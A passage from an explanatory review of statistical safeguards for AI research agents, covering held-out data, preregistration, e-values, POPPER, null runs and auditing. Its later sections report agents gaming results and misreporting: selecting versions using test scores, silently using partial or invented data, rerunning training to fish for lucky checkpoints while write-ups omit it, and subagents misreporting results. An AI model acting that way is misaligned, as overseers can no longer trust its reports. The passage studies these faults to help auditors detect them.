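But splitting makes real effects harder to find. Suppose one more feature changes the share who leave by 12 points. The agent would have an 81% chance of keeping it in the first half and a 58% chance of confirming it in the second, so it would find the feature 47% of the time. If the agent tested all 1,000 features on the whole corpus, with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, it would find the feature 69% of the time. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes this second approach, testing many features at once after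 a sparse autoencoder has learned them from a different corpus. Splitting is better when nobody can count the features, for example because the agent read the complaints and kept rewording its ideas.

#### Duplicates and related documents

The held-out half is an independent test only if its texts are unrelated to those in the searched half. If 30% of the held-out complaints are copies of complaints in the searched half, they repeat the coincidences the agent picked. In the example, this raises the chance of at least one false finding from 5% to about 18%. If every complaint has a copy in the other half, the second test repeats the first.

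Exact copies are easy to remove, and Baumann and colleagues did so for all their datasets, but related documents are harder to handle. An email often quotes the messages before it, many newspapers print the same press release, and one politician gives hundreds of speeches. A random split of the speeches will put the same speakers in both halves, so a favourite phrase of one senator who speaks often can look like a habit of the whole party and pass the held-out test.

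The remedy is to split the collection by source, so that each thread or speaker is entirely in one half. The test should also treat speakers, not speeches, as the independent cases, because fifty speeches by one person provide little evidence about anyone else. If a passing event, such as a website being down for a week, could explain the pattern, the analyst should split by date.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

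A researcher who plans to label an old corpus with a current model can defeat preregistration by running the whole analysis in private, adjusting the prompt until the result is significant, and then registering that prompt as the plan. Anyone who reruns the plan will get the same result, so the study will look reproducible.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering the analysis plan before the model that will label the texts is released. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then publishes the prompts, the decoding settings, the statistical test and the rules for handling unusable answers. The researcher also specifies which future models qualify, for example by company, price and minimum benchmark score. The first qualifying model released after registration labels the texts for the real test. This works if a prompt that produces a false result on one model usually doesn't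 produce one on the next.

To test this, they used the peer reviews from 2020 and 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on consecutive days. They asked each model which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time. They tested each model with 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a result as false if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

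With the next model, 17 of 23 false results (74%) disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering their plan on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on Grok 4.20.

However, the diary results are weak evidence because 53% is a low threshold for 100 pairs. A fair coin would reach it about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 false results were probably noise, and about 69% of such noise results would fall below the threshold if measured again. Only two results reached the 59% that a conventional significance test would require. Both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither carried over to the next model. The protocol seems to remove most of the advantage of searching for a favourable prompt, but it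 does not lower the rate of false results from an untuned prompt.

The reviews are a cleaner test, because an accurate model would attribute none of them to AI. Newer models also seemed harder to mislead in this way on them. Of the 14 models released before the registration, 11 reached the 3% threshold with at least one combination, but only one of the six later models did. Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a better model would not replace registration, because a researcher could still search for a favourable prompt on that model and would need only one.

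The main drawback is the wait for the next model. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days. The new model may also be unsuitable, as Gemini 3.5 Flash was when it gave too few usable answers about the diaries, so the plan needs a rule for moving on to another. The researchers detected no loss in the ability to confirm real effects, compared with measuring again on the same model.

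The protocol protects only against tuning to a model. If a researcher noticed a coincidence in the texts themselves, any accurate model would reproduce it by labeling those texts correctly. Guarding against this requires held-out texts as well as a new model.

#### Experiments on AI agents

The same problem arises when AI agents are the subjects of an experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a previously seen number influence an estimate. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and several other choices produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Anchoring was stronger than in people in some versions, absent in others, and reversed in others. Part of this spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, but a researcher could have reported any of these results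 from a reasonable-looking design.

Vaccaro proposes a registration form that records the exact model version, full prompts, settings, and rules for repeating or excluding answers. Researchers would also have to state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. Some economists have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a long search. The form still relies on researchers to report their pilot runs honestly. It would rely on their honesty much less if combined with the rule about unreleased models, since nobody can run a pilot on a model that isn't available.

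### Texts the model has already read

Texts held out of an agent's search may still be in the training data of the model behind it. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore anything from after the bill's date, it still completed 330 word for word. With financial headlines, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

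GPT-4o also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time. This is not evidence of memory, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model remembers a text and whether it uses that memory in a prediction.

Memory can affect labels as well as predictions. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 celebrities. When a text contradicted what was known about the celebrity, for example by describing a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models they tested relied on memory. But when the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real one 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name, even though it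 had been instructed to answer that it could not determine the occupation. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate of such labels by 12.4 points.

Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not expose them. In a study of speeches, a model that recognises a senator could similarly label a vague speech based on the senator's reputation, and the labels would match the speaker's party in both halves of the corpus. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect in Wang and Song's experiment, but it made labels for gender less reliable. Masking is harder when the text itself is recognisable, as with the bills.

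Published findings cause a related problem. Several teams have analysed the news headlines that HypotheSAEs searched, and one reported that negative words attract more clicks. A model that has read this study can propose the same hypothesis without learning anything from the search. The held-out headlines will then tend to confirm it, even if the pattern is a coincidence, because they were part of the data behind the original finding. To detect this, an overseer can ask the same model for hypotheses about the corpus before showing it any of the texts.

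The safest remedy is to use texts that the model cannot have read. Ludwig and colleagues recommend either pairing a model that has published, fixed weights with texts that appeared after its release, or using confidential documents that were never public. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that researchers should not publish their own texts and labels until the labelling is finished. A random sample from a public corpus is not enough to draw conclusions about new texts, because the model may have read the whole corpus.

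This advice conflicts with preregistration for the next model. That protocol requires a model released after the plan is registered, and a newer model is more likely to have been trained on an existing public corpus. A company's private emails can satisfy both requirements. With public texts, the researcher has to register the plan, wait for the new model, and then wait again for people to write enough new texts for the test.

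## Limiting false positives while an agent searches

Preregistration and using held-out texts only once both work by preventing the analyst from reacting to results. This gives up much of what makes an agent useful, because a good investigator uses each result to choose the next test. Several methods let the agent do this while still limiting how often it reports something false.

### Asking the agent to correct for its own search

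The easiest method is to give the agent an instruction, which Liu (2026) tested in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would forecast better than the average of all past returns. In 110 datasets, no predictor had any connection with returns. In 80 others, one predictor explained 1% of the variance in returns.

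In half of the comparison, Liu added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to claim success only if it could reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification it had tried.

| | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Real predictor detected, no rule | Real predictor detected, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
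| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Conventional regression test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but Sol also lost nine in ten of its true positives. Any stricter standard loses some true positives, but the regression test, when made strict enough to give 1% false positives, still detected the predictor about 25% of the time, so Sol and Terra lost more than they had to. Opus did slightly better than an equally strict test. The comparison favours the regression test because the test examined every predictor directly and the data contained no more complicated pattern for an agent to find.

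An overseer cannot tell in advance how strictly an agent will apply such an instruction, but can calculate the rule's error limit if a separate program applies it.

### E-values and the stopping rule

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the bets make no profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence of an effect.

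A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, this is e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5, 0.25 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 0.5. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1.

E-values from successive tests can be multiplied, even if the agent uses each result to choose the next test. If there is no effect, the next e-value averages at most 1 whatever has happened before, so multiplying by it does not raise the product on average. The product starts at 1, so its average never rises above 1. This also holds if the agent decides after each test whether to continue, just as a gambler cannot expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to leave.

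The agent can therefore stop and report a finding as soon as the product reaches 1/α. Suppose there is no real effect, and q is the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α. The final product then averages at least q × 1/α, because the other runs cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average is at most 1, q is at most α. With α = 0.1, the agent needs a product of 10, which it will reach by chance at most 10% of the time, however many tests it runs.

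Suppose three tests in a row each give a p-value of 0.04. The product rises from 2.5 to 6.25 and then to 15.6, which is above the threshold of 10, so the agent can report a finding after the third test. A Bonferroni correction for three tests at the same level would have required at least one p-value below 0.033. But the conversion makes a single strong result count for less, since one test alone reaches 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower.

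### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of agents built on this rule. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that tests can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it.

POPPER starts from a general claim, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", a protein of the immune system. A design agent predicts what the data should show if the claim were false, such as no correlation between the gene's activity and that of related genes. The agent is given the results of earlier tests and the column names in each table, but not the data itself. A second model scores each proposed test for relevance and rejects the weak ones. An execution agent then writes the code for the test and returns a p-value. The system converts this to an e-value and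 multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.

| Test of the claim about ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact with related proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with related genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Inherited variants that change the gene's activity | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

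The product passed 10, so POPPER accepted the claim. Huang and colleagues report only the p-values and three of the products, but their final value of 30.78 can be reproduced only if the failed test is given a p-value of 1. This is a safe choice because it weakens the evidence.

POPPER's developers tested it on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields and on claims about which genes regulate two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. They set the limit on false positives at 10% and allowed at most three tests per hypothesis for the published research and five for the genes.

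| Method | Published research: false positives | Published research: real effects found | Interleukin-2: false positives | Interleukin-2: real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| A general coding agent | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% |

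Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. For interferon-gamma, POPPER had 8.5% false positives and found 59.1% of the real effects.

These error rates are higher than they should be. With κ = 0.5, which fits the ZAP70 figures, three valid and independent tests would bring the product to 10 by chance only about 1% of the time, and five tests about 1.8%. The observed 8% to 10% therefore came mostly from faulty tests, and POPPER stayed near its limit because the conversion from p-values is conservative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same formula gave 23% false positives on the published research and 78% on interleukin-2.

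Nine biologists and bioinformaticians also tried 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks, half of them with shuffled data. Their error rates did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but with only nine tasks of each kind, even a difference of nine successes to five would not be significant. The difference in speed is clearer, as POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

### How agents break the guarantee

The proof assumes that each test is valid. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify 128 failed runs, and the most common problem, in 36% of them, was that the agent had misread a p-value. In one false positive, the design agent proposed to test whether variants near a gene affected immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent looked only at a score for the gene's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and turned it into a very small p-value that had nothing to do with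 interleukin-2.

Newer agents still make such mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports subtle errors of inference even on well-defined tests. No rule for combining results can correct these errors afterwards, a point *CADS* (2026) makes about automated biological experiments.

The proof also assumes that the system counts every test. An execution agent might try two methods within one round, keep the smaller p-value and treat this as choosing the better method. If the two tests are independent, the resulting e-value averages 1.33 instead of 1. After five rounds the product can average 4.2, so the proof limits the false positive rate to 42% instead of 10%. Reusing data causes a similar problem. If the agent has seen a coincidence in some records, a second test on the same records may be likely to succeed even without a real effect.

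Finally, the null hypothesis of each test has to fit the claim. Even if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, its activity may correlate with that of related genes because immune cells use all of them. A small p-value would then be correct but would not support the claim. POPPER's relevance check is meant to prevent this, but its scoring guide covers how much evidence a test would provide, not whether the test could succeed if the claim were false. Shuffled data cannot reveal this error either, because shuffling also removes the misleading correlation.

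### Many hypotheses at once

POPPER's limit applies to one hypothesis tested in many ways. If an agent submits 1,000 false hypotheses at α = 0.1, an average of up to 100 may pass. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes the same point about particle physics, where a valid rule for when to stop collecting data does not correct for the number of places searched.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual way to limit the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values and compares each one with its own threshold, so it needs the complete list before it can accept any finding. But an agent usually has to decide about one hypothesis before it generates the next.

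Online methods solve this by treating the error rate as a budget. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method called LORD. It spends a little of the budget on each test and earns some back with each discovery. The threshold for test number t is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (the sum of γ_(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries),

where W₀ is the starting budget, τ is the position of an earlier discovery, and the γ values are a decreasing series that adds up to 1. Thresholds therefore rise just after a discovery and shrink during a long series of failures. Sargsyan illustrates this with five possible improvements to a program that classifies wines, using invented p-values, a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005. The last column adds the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds.

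| Change, in order of testing | p-value | LORD threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 0.02 |
| Feature scaling | 0.048 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| Regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | 0.01 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.32 | 0.0029 | 0.05 |
| Feature selection | 0.14 | 0.00093 | 0.04 |

Both methods accept the new kernel and the regularisation, but LORD's thresholds are far stricter. For five planned tests, even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 would be easier to meet. LORD is useful when nobody knows how many tests will follow. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 0.05 led to a false discovery rate of 41%, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%. Since the target was 5%, the system probably missed effects it could have reported.

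The standard proof that LORD controls the false discovery rate requires independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the proof to streams in which p-values close together in time tend to be high or low together. An agent that keeps testing reworded versions of one idea could easily produce stronger dependence than the paper assumes.

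E-values avoid this restriction. In the e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, the analyst sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α.

With 20 hypotheses and a tolerated false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass, but five findings pass together if each has an e-value of at least 40. The 10% limit holds no matter how the hypotheses depend on one another.

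Madras and colleagues applied this to agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. The researchers then had each method use half its queries to explore and the other half to test its proposals on new answers. This brought the false discovery rate down to about the intended 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, partly because half their queries went to testing.

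### Reusing held-out data

An agent can easily get new answers from a model but can't get more of an old corpus, so it may want to reuse its held-out half. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, who proved the rule about bits of information, describes what goes wrong with such reuse.

One simulation used 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. No method can correctly predict such a label more than 50% of the time on new data. The simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated most with the label in the training data, then dropped any whose correlation did not hold up in the held-out data. With 500 attributes, the combined prediction was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only half the time on new data.

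Each check against the held-out data had seemed harmless. Each attribute needed to predict the label only about 50.6% of the time to produce the 63% accuracy, because the analyst had selected and combined 500 attributes whose chance correlations all helped the prediction.

The remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which sits between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely. When the analyst asks for a figure, such as the accuracy of a prediction, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The threshold also contains noise, so the analyst cannot work out the exact held-out value by asking many similar questions.

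This method allows more reuse of the held-out records because most answers reveal very little about them. If an idea holds up, the analyst learns only that the results on the training and held-out data were close. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) reports that the number of possible uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out records, so ten times as many records allow about a hundred times as many uses. *The Generic Holdout* notes that with ordinary reuse, the number of uses grows only in proportion to the number of records.

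In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, the analyst still found a rule that predicted well. However, the researchers used a lower threshold than their proof requires, so its guarantee does not cover the experiments. Thresholdout can also miss small false effects. With the experiments' threshold of 0.04, it would usually report 52% accuracy for a rule that is right 52% of the time on the training data but 49% on the held-out data.

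### Null runs of a whole agent

Unlike all these methods, a null run does not need valid tests, because it also counts the false findings that come from the agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent reports 12 findings in a company's emails. The overseer then gives the same agent, with the same prompt and budget, 20 shuffled copies of the emails, and it reports an average of nine findings per copy. About three quarters (9/12) of the original findings are therefore probably false.

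This is only an estimate. If the number of findings varies as random counts usually do, a search that averages nine will produce 12 or more about one time in five, so the total of 12 is weak evidence that any of the findings are real. The ratio also doesn't identify which findings are false, but the overseer can apply a stricter standard to all runs. If four of the original findings meet that standard, and the shuffled copies average 0.5 that do, the estimated share of false findings is about one in eight. An agent told to find ten patterns will find ten in any data, so it must be free to report nothing.

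In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tried null runs with OpenAI's Codex on 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Codex analysed each dataset 100 times as it was and 100 times with every column shuffled separately, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names or a statement of what the user believed.

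The average answer on the real data had to be clearly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 20%. Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one check. A single run could give a yes for any of the 11, but for five of the six that failed, the agent's average answer was no, so an overseer who ran it several times would not have been misled. The sixth, about Californian schools, shows why the shuffled runs are necessary. Its average answer was a weak yes (55.8), but 28% of the distribution overlapped with the answers on shuffled data.

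When Codex found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was did not help much, because on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with how the repeated runs turned out.

#### What shuffling must preserve

Shuffling should break only the link that the agent is investigating. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column, which also destroys the relationships between the predictors, and they suggest that future tests preserve these. Otherwise a table may list a five-year-old as widowed, and an agent that notices may become more cautious than it would be with real data, so the null run would make it look too reliable. Shuffling only the outcome, such as which customers left, keeps each record believable.

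When the overseer shuffles labels in a corpus, related texts have to stay together, just as they do in a held-out split. Suppose only one senator uses a certain phrase, in 50 speeches. Shuffling party labels senator by senator keeps all 50 speeches in one party, as in the real data. Shuffling them speech by speech would almost always split the speeches between parties, hiding the kind of coincidence that could mislead the agent. If events such as an election affect many texts at once, the overseer should also shuffle only within short periods.

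A null run still tests only for coincidences. It would not have flagged the procedural phrase that seemed typical of Republicans, because that pattern was real but had another explanation.

### Trying to refute the finding

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should first look for ways a claim could fail. A programming agent can run its code and discover that it doesn't work, but an agent that analyses existing data has no such check. More analysis mostly gives it more plausible stories. Researchers used to skip many attempts at refutation because they took time, but an agent can make them as easily as it produces the claims. Fa and Culjak therefore want every such claim to come with the best attempt to refute it. They also want journals to require code that reviewers' own agents can run and try to break.

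Two agents analysed the same American health survey, and each reported the result it had been told to find. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and it did (p = 0.0006). The other was told to find no link and got a p-value of 0.855. But the two results are compatible. For an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on the depression questionnaire, which lies within the second agent's 95% interval, from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The second agent had found a less precise analysis, which was not evidence against the link. An agent asked to refute a claim can do the same, so an overseer should check whether its result excludes the original estimate.

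Fa and Culjak praise POPPER as proof that agents can test claims critically, but object that it only reanalyses existing data. They want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between explanations, and to treat everything else as a hypothesis. POPPER also falls short of their standard because it tries to refute the absence of an effect, so a test that finds nothing only halves the product. The claim about ZAP70 passed even though its first test had a p-value of 1.0.

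Refutation also discards true findings, especially if the agent starts out assuming that a finding is false. The auditing agent in *ForkSCOPE*, by Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), treats a finding as refuted unless the evidence supports it. If such an agent rejected 90% of false findings and 30% of true ones, it would reduce a set of 80 true and 45 false findings to 56 true and about five false. The false share would fall from 36% to about 7%, but 24 true findings would be lost. An overseer can measure both rejection rates beforehand by giving the agent some findings from shuffled data and some from data with a planted effect.

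## Auditing a discovery from the report and from the logs

An auditor often receives only a finished paper, without the code or the log of the run. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for four faults in two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which turn a short task description into a complete paper. They then checked whether an auditor could find such faults from the finished paper alone.

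### Four faults in two research agents

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the agents' language models could not have memorised the answers. The data are rows of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether a row is acceptable. The agent must develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

The first possible fault was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. The agents had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 that were randomly named and ordered. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A random pick would do so once in 4,845 tries on average. Each dataset also came with the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached, which was higher for the easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices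 from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see these scores, and 18% when it could not.

To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the agent had trained on the test answers. Neither agent trained on them in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit in five runs, reaching 100% in three, because it had used only part of the data or made up new data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

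To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They could make either measure the lower of the two by adding errors to one kind of row. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the prompt listed it first, even when it was the lower one. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, the agent reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to show selective reporting. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

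The clearest fault was selection after the fact. Both agents try several versions of an experiment and score them to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five versions each, in which the versions that did best on the training and validation data also did best on the test data. They then reversed the order of the test results and changed nothing else. The choice should have stayed the same, because held-out test results should play no part in it.

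| Version the agent chose | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Reporting only the best version's test score inflates the result more when there are more versions or fewer test records. If five versions are each correct 80% of the time and make independent errors, the highest score will be about half a percentage point too high on 10,000 test records. With 100 versions and 1,000 records, it will be about three points too high.

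### What an auditor could detect

For each fault, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Some faults were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so they inserted them by editing the code and logs. Using instructions on what to look for, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

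| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Access to the logs and code made it much more accurate, but not enough to settle whether a particular paper had a fault. Suppose one paper in ten has a certain fault. An auditor with the overall rates in the last row would flag 35% of all papers, and only 22% of those would have the fault. About 3% of the papers it passed would also have it.

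Real faults may be harder to find than these figures suggest, because a fault inserted by hand is plainly visible in the edited log. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the logs. No model that reads only the paper can find a choice the paper leaves out. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reviews papers, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

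### Statements linked to their evidence

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a published paper or a notebook containing the analysis code, so readers can trace the agent's work.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) checked the system's accuracy by asking scientists to verify 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists used their own analysis or literature search and did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The counts in the table are those that fit the published percentages.

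| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The 85.5% measures how often Kosmos analysed the data correctly. The share of its findings that would hold in new data could be much lower, because a scientist who analyses the same data can confirm a pattern that is only a coincidence.

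In one of its seven published discoveries, Kosmos proposed how a genetic variant might protect against type 2 diabetes, partly by changing where a protein called ATF3 binds to DNA. It had predicted that the variant would affect 12 such proteins, then searched for them in several databases. The only significant result was for ATF3, with a p-value of 0.042. Unless that value is already corrected for multiple tests, 12 tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. Mitchener and colleagues cite independent evidence for the role of a nearby gene, but that evidence does not concern ATF3.

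They suspect that Kosmos did poorly on interpretations because it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. In the company's announcement, also called *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that the system often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". In their experience, longer runs are more likely to chase spurious correlations. They also say they often run Kosmos several times on the same goal. At launch, each run cost customers $200. A link from each statement to its code does not show how many other runs there were.

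Checking the links is slow as well. A typical discovery rests on 25 claims from eight or nine tasks, and at the measured accuracy about five of them would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues assume that one data analysis takes a scientist two hours, so redoing the work behind one discovery could take two working days.

### Reports that outrun the results

A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is accurate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Their best result, adjusted for training time, was 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen.

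When the two models failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their score. In the transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably read about the human method in training. It based its entry on that method without naming it, but the researchers could see that it had searched the code for the method's name. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 were not directly untrue. Someone who checked them sentence by sentence, as the scientists did with Kosmos, might have accepted them.

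In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after a few failed.

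Yet when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with bold claims and dropped them when tests failed. Subagents, which did parts of the work, misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught every case. Seven of the 11 researchers who had predicted the outcome had expected the agents to p-hack or pick favourable results. The real problem was that the tests were too small to justify dropping the claims, so the papers presented weak null results as findings.

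An expert could see this from the papers alone. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. The human reviewers may have been stricter because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the questions.

The two studies used different models and only a few runs, so we can't determine from them why the agents behaved so differently. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, while the others had to write a convincing paper. An overseer should be prepared for both problems. They can often judge from the paper whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they need the log to check whether the agent selected the evidence.

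### Displaying an agent's choices

Logs from hundreds of runs are too long for anyone to read in full. ForkSCOPE, the system by Balaji and colleagues that includes an auditing agent, also maps the choices made across a set of analyses. A language model first separates the lines of each script that carry out a choice from the rest. It links each choice to any sentence in the report that mentions it, then merges choices that do the same thing under different names into one option.

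Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script. For example, an analyst can either drop players with no skin-tone rating or estimate the missing ratings. In the viewer, a reader can open a fork, see which analyses used each option and look up the code for it.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the agents' red-card analyses from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, along with 19 by human teams. The system found 3,946 choices, which it grouped into 777 options and 317 forks. Only 17 forks were both common and contested. Of the forks analysed for influence on the verdict, the method for calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with it.

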